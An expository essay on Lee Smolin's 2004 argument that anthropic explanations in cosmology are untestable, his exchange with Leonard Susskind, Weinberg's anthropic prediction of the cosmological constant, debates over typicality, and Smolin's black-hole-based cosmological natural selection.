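# Lee Smolin's objection to anthropic reasoning in cosmology, and cosmological natural selection as his alternative

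## The unexplained constants of nature and the anthropic explanation

Physicists account for most of what they observe with two theories, the standard model of particle physics and the standard model of cosmology. Both contain numbers that the theories do not predict, such as the mass of the electron or the energy density of empty space. Physicists have to measure these constants of nature and insert the values into the theories. Many of the constants have values that permit stars, chemistry and life, while somewhat different values would not. The anthropic explanation is that a great many universes with different constants exist, and that we observe life-permitting constants because observers can exist only in universes that have them.

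In July 2004, the physicist Lee Smolin argued in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that anthropic explanations fall outside science because no experiment could count against them. He proposed an alternative, cosmological natural selection, a hypothesis in which universes reproduce through black holes. Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, replied within days, and the website Edge published their letters that August as *Smolin vs. Susskind*. Both men took much recent physics for granted, and they agreed on more of it than the tone of their letters suggests.

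### Thirty-five numbers

Smolin counts more than twenty adjustable constants in the particle theory and about fifteen in the cosmological one. No fundamental theory has yet explained the mass or force strength of a single elementary particle. Some of the constants are extremely small. In Planck units, which physicists build from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the strength of gravity, the proton has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁹. The cosmological constant (Λ) is the energy density of empty space, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its value in the same units is about 10⁻¹²⁰.

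The constants also appear to be tuned. By Smolin's figures, the universe would have no stable nuclei if the neutron were one percent heavier, the electron twice as massive, or the electric charge twenty percent stronger. There would be no stars or chemistry, just hydrogen gas. The neutron's mass matters because a neutron is slightly heavier than a proton and, when free, decays into one within minutes. Binding energy prevents this decay inside a nucleus, but only if the difference in mass is small. Smolin accepts the tuning as a fact that science must explain, but he disputes the anthropic explanation.

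The narrowness of the windows is less settled than that list implies. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in particle physics and a defender of anthropic reasoning, had doubts about some of them. In *Living in the Multiverse*, Weinberg (2005) examined a claim that the masses of the electron and the two lightest quarks must lie in one small region. The claim assumed that stars have to start burning hydrogen by one particular reaction, but Weinberg pointed out that another reaction would also work. Without the assumption, only one combination of the three masses is constrained, and it can lie anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 million electronvolts, a range he did not consider tight.

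### Where the other universes come from

For decades physicists expected a deeper theory to determine the values of the constants. Newton's and Maxwell's unifications had each left fewer things unexplained. More recent attempts at unification have increased the number of unexplained constants. The simplest supersymmetric extension of the particle theory, which gives every known particle a partner, has more than a hundred free constants.

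String theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings, was supposed to explain the constants. It requires six dimensions of space beyond the three we see, and theorists assume that the extra six are curled up too small to notice. A curled-up space of this kind typically has tens or hundreds of holes, and a field similar to a magnetic field can pass through each hole in a whole number of units. Every choice of those whole numbers gives a different "vacuum", a settled state of space with its own particles, forces and constants.

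In 2003 Susskind, in *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory*, explained what this means for Λ, drawing on work that Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski had published three years before. The energy density of a vacuum has the form

Λ = Λ₀ + c₁n₁² + c₂n₂² + … + c_N n_N²

Here Λ₀ is a large negative starting value, each n is the number of units of field through one hole, and the c's depend on the shape of the curled-up space. The sum can be tiny even if no term is. If N is 200 and each n can take ten values, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sums, so closely spaced that some should fall within 10⁻¹²⁰ of zero by chance. Sujay Ashok and Michael Douglas estimated the number of vacua at 10¹⁰⁰ to 10⁵⁰⁰. Susskind called the collection the landscape because one can picture the vacua as valleys, with the altitude of each valley floor representing its Λ.

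The string landscape is a conjecture. The best example in 2003, by Shamit Kachru and three colleagues, was so contrived that Susskind compared it to a Rube Goldberg contraption. This did not trouble him, since a vacuum needs only to be habitable, not elegant. Smolin thought the evidence very weak. Kachru's group had shown that the low-energy physics of such a vacuum makes sense, which is necessary for the vacuum to exist but does not prove that it does. Dine, in *Is There a String Theory Landscape*, also examined the evidence critically, but concluded that if the landscape is real, anthropic explanations of some quantities are "almost inevitable".

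To turn a catalogue of possible laws into an ensemble, meaning a collection of universes that actually exist, together with how often each kind occurs, some process has to produce the universes. The usual candidate is eternal inflation. Inflation is the hypothesis that the very early universe expanded exponentially, driven by a field with a large energy. The expansion stopped when the field rolled down into a valley and its energy turned into heat. In many versions of the theory, inflation continues in some places because quantum fluctuations push the field back uphill there. These places expand so fast that they always occupy more volume than the places where the field has come down.

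On Susskind's landscape, a region in a high valley keeps inflating, and bubbles form inside it where space has tunnelled through to a lower valley. Further bubbles form inside those. The space between bubbles expands too fast for any signal to cross, so each bubble is in effect a separate universe. Over unlimited time, the bubbles sample all or much of the landscape. Susskind admitted that this account has a serious gap, because physicists know how to apply quantum mechanics only within a single observer's horizon, and the other bubbles all lie beyond it. He wrote that this kind of cosmology has no firm basis until someone finds the rules for the whole.

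### Selection by observers

Susskind, Weinberg, Vilenkin and Andrei Linde, one of the inventors of inflation, all thought that if the ensemble exists, the remaining step is common sense. In *Smolin vs. Susskind*, Susskind argues for this using the example of our planet's temperature. The visible universe contains at least 10²³ solar systems, and temperatures in it run from nearly absolute zero to trillions of degrees. No law requires the earth's temperature to be between the freezing and boiling points of water. The earth's distance from the sun could explain its temperature, but then that distance would need explaining. Life of our kind needs liquid water, so creatures like us can ask about their planet's temperature only if it is in that range.

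Susskind thought that the existence of life could determine only those features of the laws of physics that vary from place to place and that life depends on. Weinberg drew the same parallel and acknowledged that physicists may now have to give up calculating some of the constants, just as Newton had to give up Kepler's hope of calculating the relative sizes of the planets' orbits from first principles.

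The obvious weakness of this comparison is that astronomers can see other planets, but nobody has seen another universe. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013), a review sympathetic to anthropic arguments, concedes that these arguments lose their scientific credibility without some kind of landscape in the fundamental theory. The string landscape mattered so much to supporters of anthropic reasoning because it could provide one.

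So far the reasoning only excludes values. To get from there to an expected value takes one more premise, the typicality assumption: that we are a random member of some stated class of observers. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin put it forward in 1995 and named it the principle of mediocrity. Ordinary anthropic reasoning, as he describes it in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, gives zero probability to constants that rule out life and stops there. Vilenkin went on to weight every universe by the number of civilizations in it, so that

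probability of observing a value ∝ (how often universes with that value arise) × (civilizations per universe)

We should then expect to find ourselves near the peak of that distribution. In *Open universes, inflation, and the anthropic principle* he presents this as an extension of the Copernican idea that our position in space is not special. He grants that our civilization might be special in some respects, and claims only that most predictions made this way should be correct.

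### Weinberg's argument about Λ

The most prominent example of anthropic reasoning is Weinberg's treatment of the cosmological constant, Λ. Quantum fluctuations in known fields, at energies physicists understand well, contribute an energy density about 10⁵⁶ times larger than observation allows, so something would have to cancel it to 56 decimal places. No one could find a mechanism that did this, and most physicists supposed that some undiscovered principle made Λ exactly zero.

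Weinberg took a different line in 1987. Galaxies grow from patches of the early universe that are slightly denser than average, whose gravity pulls in more matter. Matter thins out as space expands, while the energy of empty space does not, so a positive Λ eventually wins and drives matter apart. A patch that has not collapsed by then never will. In Weinberg's simple model, a spherical patch whose density exceeds the average by a fraction δ collapses only if

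δ³ ≥ 1.46 × (energy density of empty space ÷ average density of matter)

where both δ and the density of matter refer to the same early time. Raise Λ a thousandfold and the patch needs ten times the excess. With the other constants held fixed, galaxies can form only if Λ is less than about 200 times the present density of matter. (A large negative Λ is no better, since the universe would collapse again before life had time to evolve.)

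That is an upper bound, and a value of exactly zero would satisfy it. The second step uses typicality. If Λ is small only because observers could not exist otherwise, we should not expect it to be far smaller than they require. Suppose the average temperature of the earth, Susskind's example of a habitable planet, turned out to be 50 degrees Celsius to a hundred decimal places, exactly midway between freezing and boiling. Life does not need such precision, so we would look for another cause. Similarly, a Λ of exactly zero, or one thousands of times below the bound, would have been evidence against the anthropic explanation.

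Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, turned this into a calculation. They assumed that before any selection all values of Λ in the habitable range are equally likely, because the range is tiny by the standards of particle physics and nothing known singles out zero. They compared Λ to the temperature of Antarctic ice, which must stay between absolute zero and the melting point, but which no one expects to behave peculiarly at zero Fahrenheit. They then assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies.

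In the resulting distribution, ninety percent of observers would measure a Λ between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average, and fewer than three percent would measure one below a hundredth of the average. According to the paper, the anthropic argument would not explain Λ if its true value proved to be more than two orders of magnitude below the average. Weinberg later recalled that the journal's editor disliked anthropic papers, and that he and his two coauthors had to present theirs as a strong argument for abandoning the anthropic explanation if Λ turned out too small.

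In 1998, observations of distant supernovae showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implied that empty space has an energy density about 2.3 times the present density of matter. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin wrote in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* that this came as "a total surprise". Almost everyone Susskind knew had been certain that the constant was zero. The surprise was not quite total for cosmologists, since Martel and colleagues had already noted persistent hints of a positive constant, up to three times the matter density. Weinberg's 1987 argument therefore has a better claim than theirs to being a blind prediction.

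The measured cosmological constant is on the low side of Weinberg's prediction. Smolin reports the chance of a value that small as 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions. Weinberg himself gave 12%, and in 2005 he raised it to 15.6% using better data, with a median predicted value of 13.3 times the matter density. The figure fell to 7.2% when he changed his estimate of how large a collapsing region must be to retain the heavy elements its first stars make. Hong, Stewart and Zoe (2011), in *Anthropic Likelihood for the Cosmological Constant and the Primordial Density Perturbation Amplitude*, got about 23% from Weinberg's model and about 5% from one in which observers arise only in objects of a certain mass at a certain time. None of these probabilities is low enough to discredit the prediction, but they vary by a factor of roughly four depending on guesses about where observers live,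 which nobody can check at present.

Even so, most physicists thought no rival had explained Λ as well as the anthropic argument. *Naturalness* (2022), a white paper on the unexplained small numbers of physics, describes the anthropic explanation as both the most popular among high-energy physicists and the most controversial.

### The exchange of 2004

Susskind's 2003 paper connected the two lines of thought by proposing that string theory could provide the variety of universes that Weinberg's argument needed. Not everyone welcomed this. Weinberg had heard the string theorist David Gross say of anthropic arguments, "I hate it." Smolin, more unusually, was pleased that Susskind had come round to the idea of a landscape of string theories, but dismayed by the anthropic conclusion. He had been writing about such a landscape since the 1990s, having borrowed the word from the "fitness landscapes"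 of evolutionary biology.

Smolin's paper of July 2004, which Bernard Carr reprinted in the 2007 collection *Universe or Multiverse?*, set out the objection at length. Smolin wrote to Susskind asking for comments. Susskind had not read the paper and requested a summary, which Smolin sent on 26 July. Two days later, after only a quick look at the paper, Susskind circulated an "Answer to Smolin" to a list of physicists. Smolin replied to the same list on 29 July, and Susskind wrote a second note the same day, this time attacking cosmological natural selection.

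John Brockman, the editor of Edge, then asked both men for a final letter. They agreed that each would write one letter without seeing the other's, and that neither would make changes afterwards. Edge published the whole exchange on 18 August. By then they had established that they both believed in a landscape of possible laws and in universes that give rise to other universes. They disagreed about how the universes multiply and whether a theory of universes that no one can observe can be tested.

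## Smolin's argument that anthropic explanations cannot be tested, and the replies

The anthropic reasoning that Smolin attacks has two premises:

A. A vast ensemble of universes exists, with different constants, and we can observe only our own.

B. The constants vary at random across the ensemble, and values like ours are rare.

Smolin calls a theory falsifiable if it implies a definite result for a feasible experiment, so that the opposite result would refute at least one premise. He argues that A and B imply no such result. If they are true, our universe belongs to the ensemble, so any property physicists discover in it belongs to at least one member. An improbable discovery would not count against the premises either, because our universe is already improbable under B.

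That last step is not justified as it stands. According to B, universes like ours are rare in the whole ensemble, but what we should expect to see depends on how common they are among the universes that contain observers. Similarly, planets with liquid water may be a tiny minority, yet every creature like us lives on one. A and B predict nothing by themselves, but they might if we add the typicality assumption, which is what much of the dispute is about.

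### Is falsifiability the right standard?

Smolin knew that philosophers had qualified the idea of falsifiability since Karl Popper proposed it. He kept it because a failed prediction can disprove a theory, even though a successful one does not prove it, and this allows experts who begin by disagreeing to settle the matter from shared evidence. Without such predictions, they might never agree. He thought string theory was already close to that situation. Its supporters could say that one of its many solutions predicted some new effect, claim a success if the effect appeared, and lose nothing if it did not.

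Susskind had heard so many important ideas called unfalsifiable that he had begun to doubt whether any idea of merit escaped the charge. Opponents of quarks complained that no one could ever separate a quark from the particle containing it. Critics of inflation said that the opaque, hot early universe hid the evidence. Darwin could not go back millions of years to watch natural selection at work. Lamarck's theory that parents pass on acquired traits was easy to test, but it was wrong. Susskind expected that physicists would eventually find indirect tests of the landscape too.

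Somebody eventually found a test in all three of his cases. The cases are good evidence that physicists should be patient with an untested idea, but not that an idea can do without tests indefinitely. His example of a planet with a temperature exactly midway between freezing and boiling is a better answer to Smolin. Its inhabitants live under permanent cloud and cannot see any other planet, but they could still conclude from their own thermometers that the needs of life did not explain the temperature.

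Two other physicists, Sean Carroll and Joseph Polchinski, have argued that we should judge multiverse theories as we judge other theories, by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they account for the data compared with their rivals. On this view, unobservable universes are no worse than unobservable quarks, provided that the theory implying them explains what we can observe better than its rivals do. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires working out how probable our observations are if the multiverse exists.

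### Carbon and galaxies

Smolin accepts one kind of anthropic argument, which Robert Dicke used to explain a coincidence noticed by Paul Dirac. Dirac had found that, in Planck units, the age of the universe is roughly the inverse cube of the proton's mass, and he proposed that a constant of nature changes with time. Dicke's explanation was simpler. Intelligent life needs billions of years of evolution near a stable star, and the physics of stars implies that these conditions hold only in the era when Dirac's coincidence does. This is a selection effect among the eras of one universe, and nobody doubts that the other eras exist.

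Smolin thinks that the other famous successes were not anthropic at all. Fred Hoyle predicted that the carbon nucleus must have a resonance, an energy level that lets stars make carbon in quantity, and experimenters found it. Smolin sets out the argument as follows:

1. X is necessary for life. (X: the universe is full of carbon.)
2. X is true of our universe.
3. The laws of physics, together with other facts Y, imply that if X is true, so is Z. (Y: carbon can come only from stars. Z: the resonance exists.)
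4. Therefore Z is true.

He then asks which premise physicists would have given up if the resonance had not been there. They would have checked Hoyle's calculation, or looked for another source of carbon, such as collisions between neutron stars. They would not have questioned whether life needs carbon, so the prediction does not depend on the first premise. Replacing that premise with "we live in one of many universes, and must be in one where X is true" makes no difference. A missing resonance would be a puzzle about our universe, however many others there were.

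Weinberg's upper bound on Λ has the same form, where X is that galaxies are plentiful and Z is that Λ is below about 200 times the density of matter. If astronomers had measured a Λ ten times the bound, they would have had to explain how galaxies formed anyway. Smolin says that a robot or "a disembodied spirit" could make the argument equally well.

This is right about prediction, as Susskind conceded for the upper bound, but it does not refute the anthropic argument as an explanation. The ensemble was supposed to explain why Λ is small. We can infer from the galaxies that Λ is small, just as we can infer from a wet street that it has rained, but the galaxies do not cause Λ to be small.

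### How far below the bound?

Susskind replied that Smolin had misidentified Weinberg's prediction. Weinberg claimed that if observers are the only reason Λ is small, Λ should not be orders of magnitude smaller than observers require.

This claim passes Smolin's own test. If astronomers had found a Λ a million times below the bound, galaxies would still exist, and the theory of how they form would not be in doubt. We would instead doubt the premises that Λ varies across an ensemble, that all values in the habitable range are equally common there, and that we are typical observers. But we can use a principle to test a theory only if we are surer of the principle than of the theory. Smolin answered that he knew of no independent reason to believe we are typical, so a failed prediction might show only that we are not.

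He also denied that Weinberg's forecast was the only correct one. Rafael Sorkin had predicted Λ from the hypothesis that spacetime consists of a finite number of indivisible events, without appealing to observers. According to *O Nature, Where Art Thou?* (2026), Sorkin expected in the late 1980s and early 1990s that Λ would fluctuate over cosmic history, with a present size of roughly 10⁻¹²⁰ in natural units.

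Smolin mainly objected that Weinberg's result depends on which constants vary. The early universe was slightly denser in some places than in others, by about one part in 100,000. Cosmologists call the size of these fluctuations Q. If Q were larger, galaxies would form earlier, so they could form even with a larger Λ. The largest Λ that still allows galaxies grows as Q³, so making Q ten times larger raises that limit a thousandfold. If Q varies as well as Λ, universes with large values of both would have plenty of galaxies, and we would have to explain why we are not in one.

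In *Anthropic Distribution for Cosmological Constant and Primordial Density Perturbations*, Graesser, Hsu and colleagues calculated how letting Q vary changes the chance of a Λ as small as ours. They let Q range from a tenth to ten times its observed value, and a little further in some runs. The chance is 5% to 12% with Q fixed, but between 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with Q varying. Smolin quotes only the lowest figure. The result also depends on the prior probability of each Q, meaning how often it arises before we take observers into account. If the prior falls as 1/Q³, the chance goes back up to 5% or 7%. Smolin complained that anyone could choose a prior to get the answer they wanted, and no one could prove them wrong.

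Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe*, answered that the prediction survives if we state it in terms of the ratio

y = Λ / (ρσ³)

where ρ is the density of matter and σ, which is proportional to Q, measures how uneven matter is on the scale of a galaxy. The fraction of matter that ends up in large galaxies depends only on y. Rewritten in terms of y and σ, the probability splits into two independent factors:

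P(y, σ) ∝ [σ³ × prior(σ)] × [fraction of matter in large galaxies at y]

The prediction for y is therefore the same whatever the prior for Q. With 95% confidence, y should lie between 0.043 and 16, and the observed value does. Graesser and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that a typical ratio does not explain why Λ and Q are both so small.

Garriga and Vilenkin also rejected the priors that had made Q a problem. In simple models of inflation, the number that sets Q also affects how much space expands, so there is no reason to expect all of that number's small values to be equally common. But regions with small Q expand so much more that a Q of 10⁻⁶ becomes many orders of magnitude more likely than the observed 10⁻⁵. They concluded that these models could not account for the fluctuations, and turned to models in which a separate field produces them. In the simplest of those, the observed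 Q has a probability of about 1%, and models with three such fields avoid the difficulty.

This episode partly supports both sides. Anthropic reasoning ruled out a class of models, provided the ensemble exists and we are typical. But the replacement had an adjustable number of fields, and nobody had independent evidence for the right number.

### Other ways to count observers

Even with Q fixed, the calculation depends on which galaxies can support life. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues, in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, found that if the smallest known dwarf galaxies can support life, the observed Λ is nearly a thousand times smaller than the median prediction. If life needs a galaxy as large as ours, the gap shrinks to a factor of 22, but they saw no compelling reason to assume that it does.

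They proposed a different weighting that counts only what happens inside a "causal diamond", the largest region across which matter can interact, given that nothing travels faster than light. Observation uses up free energy and so produces entropy, or disorder. They therefore assumed that the number of observations is proportional to the entropy that matter produces within the diamond. Most of this entropy comes from dust that absorbs starlight and gives off more than a hundred infrared photons for each optical one. A smaller Λ makes the diamond larger, which compensates for the rarity of small values. The observed Λ falls well within the favoured range.

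The causal entropic principle does not need a minimum galaxy size, and Bousso and colleagues expected it to be much less sensitive to Q. But they devised it after astronomers had measured Λ, and it requires us to ignore everything outside the diamond. *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda* (2009) warns that a different choice of weighting can easily turn a likely value into an exponentially disfavoured one.

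More recent work has replaced the crude count of matter in galaxies with models of star formation. *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016) reports a chance of 6.7% with no minimum galaxy size. Barnes and colleagues (2018) and Oh and colleagues (2022) ran detailed simulations of universes with different values of Λ. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) used a simpler model that could follow star formation indefinitely into the future, for values of Λ up to 100,000 times ours.

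Sorini and colleagues found that our universe will eventually turn 23% of its ordinary matter into stars, close to the maximum of 27%. This is weak support for the anthropic explanation, because the fraction falls slowly as Λ rises, dropping below 5% only beyond a hundred times our value, and large values span a much wider range than small ones. The median observer would therefore measure a Λ 539 times ours.

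| Calculation | What the number of observers depends on | Chance of a Λ as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Graesser and colleagues, Q varying | matter in galaxies | 0.01–0.3% |
| *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* | mass of stars | 6.7% |
| Barnes and colleagues | stars, per unit of mass | 1.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues | stars, within the causal diamond | 73% |
| Oh and colleagues | stars | 12.9% |
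| Sorini and colleagues, all Λ equally likely | stars | 0.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues, all vacuum energy scales equally likely | stars | 39% |

The last row assumes that an energy scale is drawn at random and that Λ is proportional to its fourth power, which makes small values of Λ much more common. Sorini and colleagues knew of no good argument for this assumption. They concluded from the 0.5% that either the anthropic approach is invalid or more than Λ must vary. Their model does not explicitly include the energy released around giant black holes, which might suppress star formation at large Λ and so raise the 0.5%. The spread in the table supports Smolin's complaint that the answer depends on the choice of ensemble and weighting. But Sorini and colleagues treated their result as evidence against the simplest version of the ensemble, which weakens his claim that no observation could count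 against it.

### Are we typical?

Smolin thought the assumption that we are typical was too vague to use. He pointed out that he does not live in the world's most populous city or country, or belong to its largest ethnic group. Everyone is typical in some respects and not in others, so the assumption means nothing until someone specifies the class we are supposed to be typical of.

Smolin also tried to show that anthropic reasoning gives false results, using the doomsday argument. This argument assumes that I am typical of all humans who will ever live, so roughly as many people will live after me as before me. Since the population has been growing exponentially, it should soon collapse. But someone who argued the same way ten thousand years ago would have been wrong, because many more people have lived since then than before. Smolin says that the conclusion is false in every case we can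 check.

Smolin's historical test can check only the early cases. Suppose every human who ever lives says, "I am not among the first 5% of humans." Exactly 95% of them will be right. If 100 billion people have lived so far, the first 5 billion were certainly wrong, because nineteen times as many people have already followed them. Nobody can yet be proved right, because that would require knowing how many people are still to come. Every case settled so far would therefore be a failure even if the reasoning were perfectly good, so the test cannot show whether the reasoning is good.

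The doomsday argument may still fail for other reasons. Smolin reports the physicist Fotini Markopoulou's objection that calling someone typical by order of birth already requires assuming that the total number of humans is finite, and hence that the population will decline at some point.

Hartle and Srednicki (2007) made a more general attack in *Are We Typical?* They argued that we could live in a universe where we are not typical, and that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us unusual. They also argued that we should say so when we assume in a calculation that we are typical.

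The main objection to their view concerns ordinary experiments. Suppose a theory gives some result a one-in-a-million chance, and a laboratory gets that result. We would normally doubt the theory. But if the universe contains N similar laboratories, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

which is almost 1 when N is many millions. If all we may use is the fact that some laboratory got the result, a large enough universe makes every theory safe. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) concludes that Hartle and Srednicki's prescription would put an end to experimental science. Building a second laboratory would even make the results of the first less conclusive. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Don Page agreed that a theory can be true even if it makes us atypical, but argued that such a theory gives our observations a low probability, which counts against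 it.

Garriga and Vilenkin replied that we should consider ourselves typical of the class of observers who have exactly the information we have. This deals with Smolin's examples, since he knows which country he lives in and should not reason as if he did not. This rule is harder to apply to a multiverse, where we would need to know how many such observers each kind of universe contains. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) questions whether assuming typicality is justified even within this class.

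Srednicki and Hartle later offered a compromise in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), proposing that physicists state the assumption about typicality openly and test it together with the theory. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) similarly argues that we can neither assume typicality nor ignore it, because it changes the predictions. The drawback is that different pairs of theory and assumption can predict the same observations. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends some typicality assumptions as necessary starting points for any inquiry, such as the assumption that repeated measurements are typical of what we are studying. Further measurements can correct that assumption if it is wrong, but we have no comparable way to correct a mistake about our place among the civilizations of other universes.

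### What a testable ensemble would need

Smolin thought that some theories of many universes could be tested. To be testable, such a theory must predict a property that life does not require. Most life-bearing universes produced by the theory's mechanism must have this property, while few life-bearing universes picked at random from all possible ones would have it. Nobody must have looked for the property yet, and a feasible experiment must be able to show that it is absent.

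He argued that eternal inflation cannot meet these conditions for most of the constants. It produces universes at energies so high that the masses of electrons and quarks are negligible. These masses hardly affect how many universes form, so their values should be distributed as if at random. Λ is a partial exception, because the energy of empty space drives inflation.

Smolin's comparison with random choice is too strict. Weinberg's prediction fails Smolin's conditions because a Λ not far below the bound is what we would expect from a random ensemble. Yet measuring Λ helped physicists choose between that ensemble and the theory most of them preferred, in which some principle made Λ exactly zero.

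When Smolin's conditions hold, the evidence can be strong. Suppose that 99% of life-bearing universes have some property if the theory is true, but only 1% do if the constants are random. If we look for the property in our universe and do not find it, the result favours random constants by 99 to 1, because it had a probability of 99% under random constants and 1% under the theory. It does not strictly refute the theory, since one life-bearing universe in a hundred would lack the property even if the theory were true. The odds also depend on our universe being a typical life-bearing member of the ensemble, as Smolin assumes.

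## How cosmological natural selection works, and the theoretical objections to it

Smolin published cosmological natural selection in 1992, twelve years before his exchange with Susskind. He wanted an example of a many-universe theory that observations could refute. He borrowed the theory's logic from biology, the only science that had already explained how improbable complexity arises.

### A universe inside every black hole

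According to general relativity, matter that collapses into a black hole ends at a singularity, where its density becomes infinite and time stops. Quantum effects should become important before that happens, and in the 1960s John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt conjectured that these effects would reverse the collapse. Since nothing can come back out through a black hole's horizon, the matter would expand into a new region of space, invisible from outside. Smolin supposes that every black hole produces a new universe in this way, and that our big bang was the rebound of a collapse in an earlier universe. He estimates that our universe contains at least 10¹⁸ black holes, which would give it at least as many offspring.

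Smolin also hypothesizes that the constants of nature change by a small random amount each time a universe is born, while the form of the laws stays the same. McCabe, in *Extending cosmological natural selection*, points out that the theory therefore cannot explain why the universe obeys relativity and quantum theory. The theory relies on both, because black holes require relativity and the rebound requires quantum theory.

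The fitness function gives the average number of black holes, and so of offspring, for a universe with given constants. The philosopher Vaas objected in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* that universes do not compete for scarce resources, so biologists would not call this natural selection. He accepted that this was a criticism of the name and not of the theory. The mechanism requires only that universes vary, that this variation affects how many offspring they have, and that offspring resemble their parents.

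### Why most universes should be near a peak

Suppose that universes with one set of constants have 12 offspring each, universes with another set have 10, and all offspring inherit their parents' constants exactly. If each line starts with a single universe, then after n generations

(size of first line) ÷ (size of second line) = 12ⁿ ÷ 10ⁿ = 1.2ⁿ

The ratio is about 6 after ten generations and about 9,000 after fifty. A modest advantage in the number of black holes is therefore enough for one set of constants to dominate, if the offspring universes inherit the advantage.

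The changes at each birth must therefore be small. We can picture the fitness function as a landscape in which altitude represents the number of black holes. Small changes let a line of universes climb a hill over many generations and then stay near the top. If the changes were large, the offspring of a universe near a summit would land anywhere, and the constants would be distributed as if at random. Smolin counts a change as small if it is much less than the change needed to alter the number of black holes significantly.

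After enough generations, almost every universe should have constants near a local maximum for black hole production. If ours is typical, almost no small change in its constants would increase the number of black holes it produces, which is the theory's main prediction.

The theory predicts that most small changes to our universe's constants would not increase the number of black holes, but it does not predict that our universe has more black holes than any other possible universe. *The status of cosmological natural selection* explains that lineages of universes that start with different constants may evolve toward different local maxima in the number of black holes, and that finding the highest would require knowing how that number varies across all possible constants. Universes near a higher maximum might well outnumber those near ours, but the prediction about small changes would hold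 for them too. It is also the only version of the prediction that astrophysicists can hope to check, because they understand how stars behave only when the constants are close to their actual values.

### What carbon has to do with black holes

Smolin thinks most black holes form when massive stars die. Such stars form in giant molecular clouds, which have to cool to between 5 and 20 degrees above absolute zero before they can produce massive stars efficiently. According to Smolin, carbon monoxide does most of the cooling, because its molecules radiate energy as they vibrate. Dust grains made of carbon and ice shield the clouds from starlight that would reheat them. Shock waves from supernovas and from the hot gas around existing massive stars then cause new massive stars to form.

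A universe without stable carbon and oxygen would therefore have fewer massive stars and fewer black holes. Critics suggested that a universe made only of neutrons would produce more black holes, since no nuclear reactions would delay the collapse of its stars. Smolin answered that clouds in such a universe could not cool efficiently enough to form many massive stars. Other constants matter for similar reasons; for example, supernovas would release less energy if the weak nuclear force were much stronger or much weaker. In the 1990s, Smolin counted eight known changes to the constants that would reduce the number of black holes, and none that would clearly increase it.

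Carbon's role in star formation is open to doubt. Vaas noted that hydrogen also cools gas efficiently and that the first stars formed without carbon. Bramante and Raj likewise deny that stars have ever needed organic chemistry to form, in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024). Smolin's argument requires that carbon considerably increase the number of massive stars, but not that stars need it to form.

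Even if Smolin is right about carbon, the link between black holes and life is a separate hypothesis, as McCabe stresses. Universes could evolve by natural selection towards constants that rule out life. Vaas imagines a universe of giant, short-lived stars with many black holes but no observers, and another in which life flourishes although supernovas leave no black holes.

Smolin admits that his theory explains why the constants favor both black holes and life, but that this does not test the theory. Observers need carbon and long-lived stars, so they would find both whether or not universes reproduce. A test has to use a constant that affects the number of black holes but makes little difference to life.

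The theory has never had many supporters. In his exchange with Smolin, Susskind called it extremely clever and said it deserved more attention than it got. He had found only 11 citations of one of Smolin's early papers on it, four of them by Smolin. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 6.2% of the physicists attributed the values of the constants to a Darwinian process such as baby universes inside black holes, 19.9% attributed them to anthropic selection in a multiverse, and 26% thought they needed no explanation.

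### Competition from eternal inflation

Susskind argued in *Cosmic Natural Selection* that inflating space could outpace black holes in producing universes. Inflating space grows fastest where Λ is largest, so if the fastest reproducers dominate, as Smolin's logic implies, we should live in a universe with the largest possible Λ, and we clearly do not. Susskind compared Smolin to Gregor Samsa, the man in Kafka's story who wakes up as an insect. Samsa would be foolish to conclude that he must be a bacterium because bacteria outnumber everything else, since his ability to wonder about it makes him an exception.

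Smolin replied that eternal inflation cannot explain the masses of electrons and light quarks, because those masses hardly affect inflation. This is a good reason to hope that black holes are the main source of universes, but it is not evidence that they are, since inflation could still produce nearly all universes. Smolin also pointed out that black holes would have been producing universes for a great many generations, and that no one had calculated which process would produce more universes.

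They also disagreed about which process physicists understand better. Smolin said that we can observe black holes and know the physics that governs how many there are. Susskind found this "a bit disingenuous", because the theory depends on what happens at the singularity, which physicists understand least of all. Each was right about a different part of the theory, since physicists can use ordinary astrophysics to estimate how many black holes a universe makes, but not to determine whether any of them produces a new universe.

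In 2006 Smolin gave a different answer. If universes form through both black holes and eternal inflation, every universe has some number N of ancestors that reproduced through black holes. The main prediction will hold for universes with very large N, however many others inflation produces. Eternal inflation therefore doesn't undermine the prediction, provided that our universe has many such ancestors.

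### Can a universe inherit its constants?

Selection fails if offspring universes do not resemble their parents, and Susskind gave two reasons why they would not. One was that the string landscape contains many vacua with almost the same Λ, but they are not next to one another. If each vacuum is pictured as a valley whose altitude is its Λ, the valley usually has high mountains around it, and the neighbouring valleys can have quite different altitudes. Matter in a rebound would reach the enormous energy density at which quantum gravity takes over. Susskind compared expecting Λ to stay nearly the same after this to pushing a bowling ball to the top of a very high mountain and expecting it to roll down into another valley, out of 10¹²⁰, at almost exactly the original altitude.

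Smolin did not share this intuition and said that no calculation was detailed enough to settle the matter. He accepted that if Susskind was right, string theory and cosmological natural selection could not both be true. This concession is serious because the string landscape is the best-developed account of how the constants could vary.

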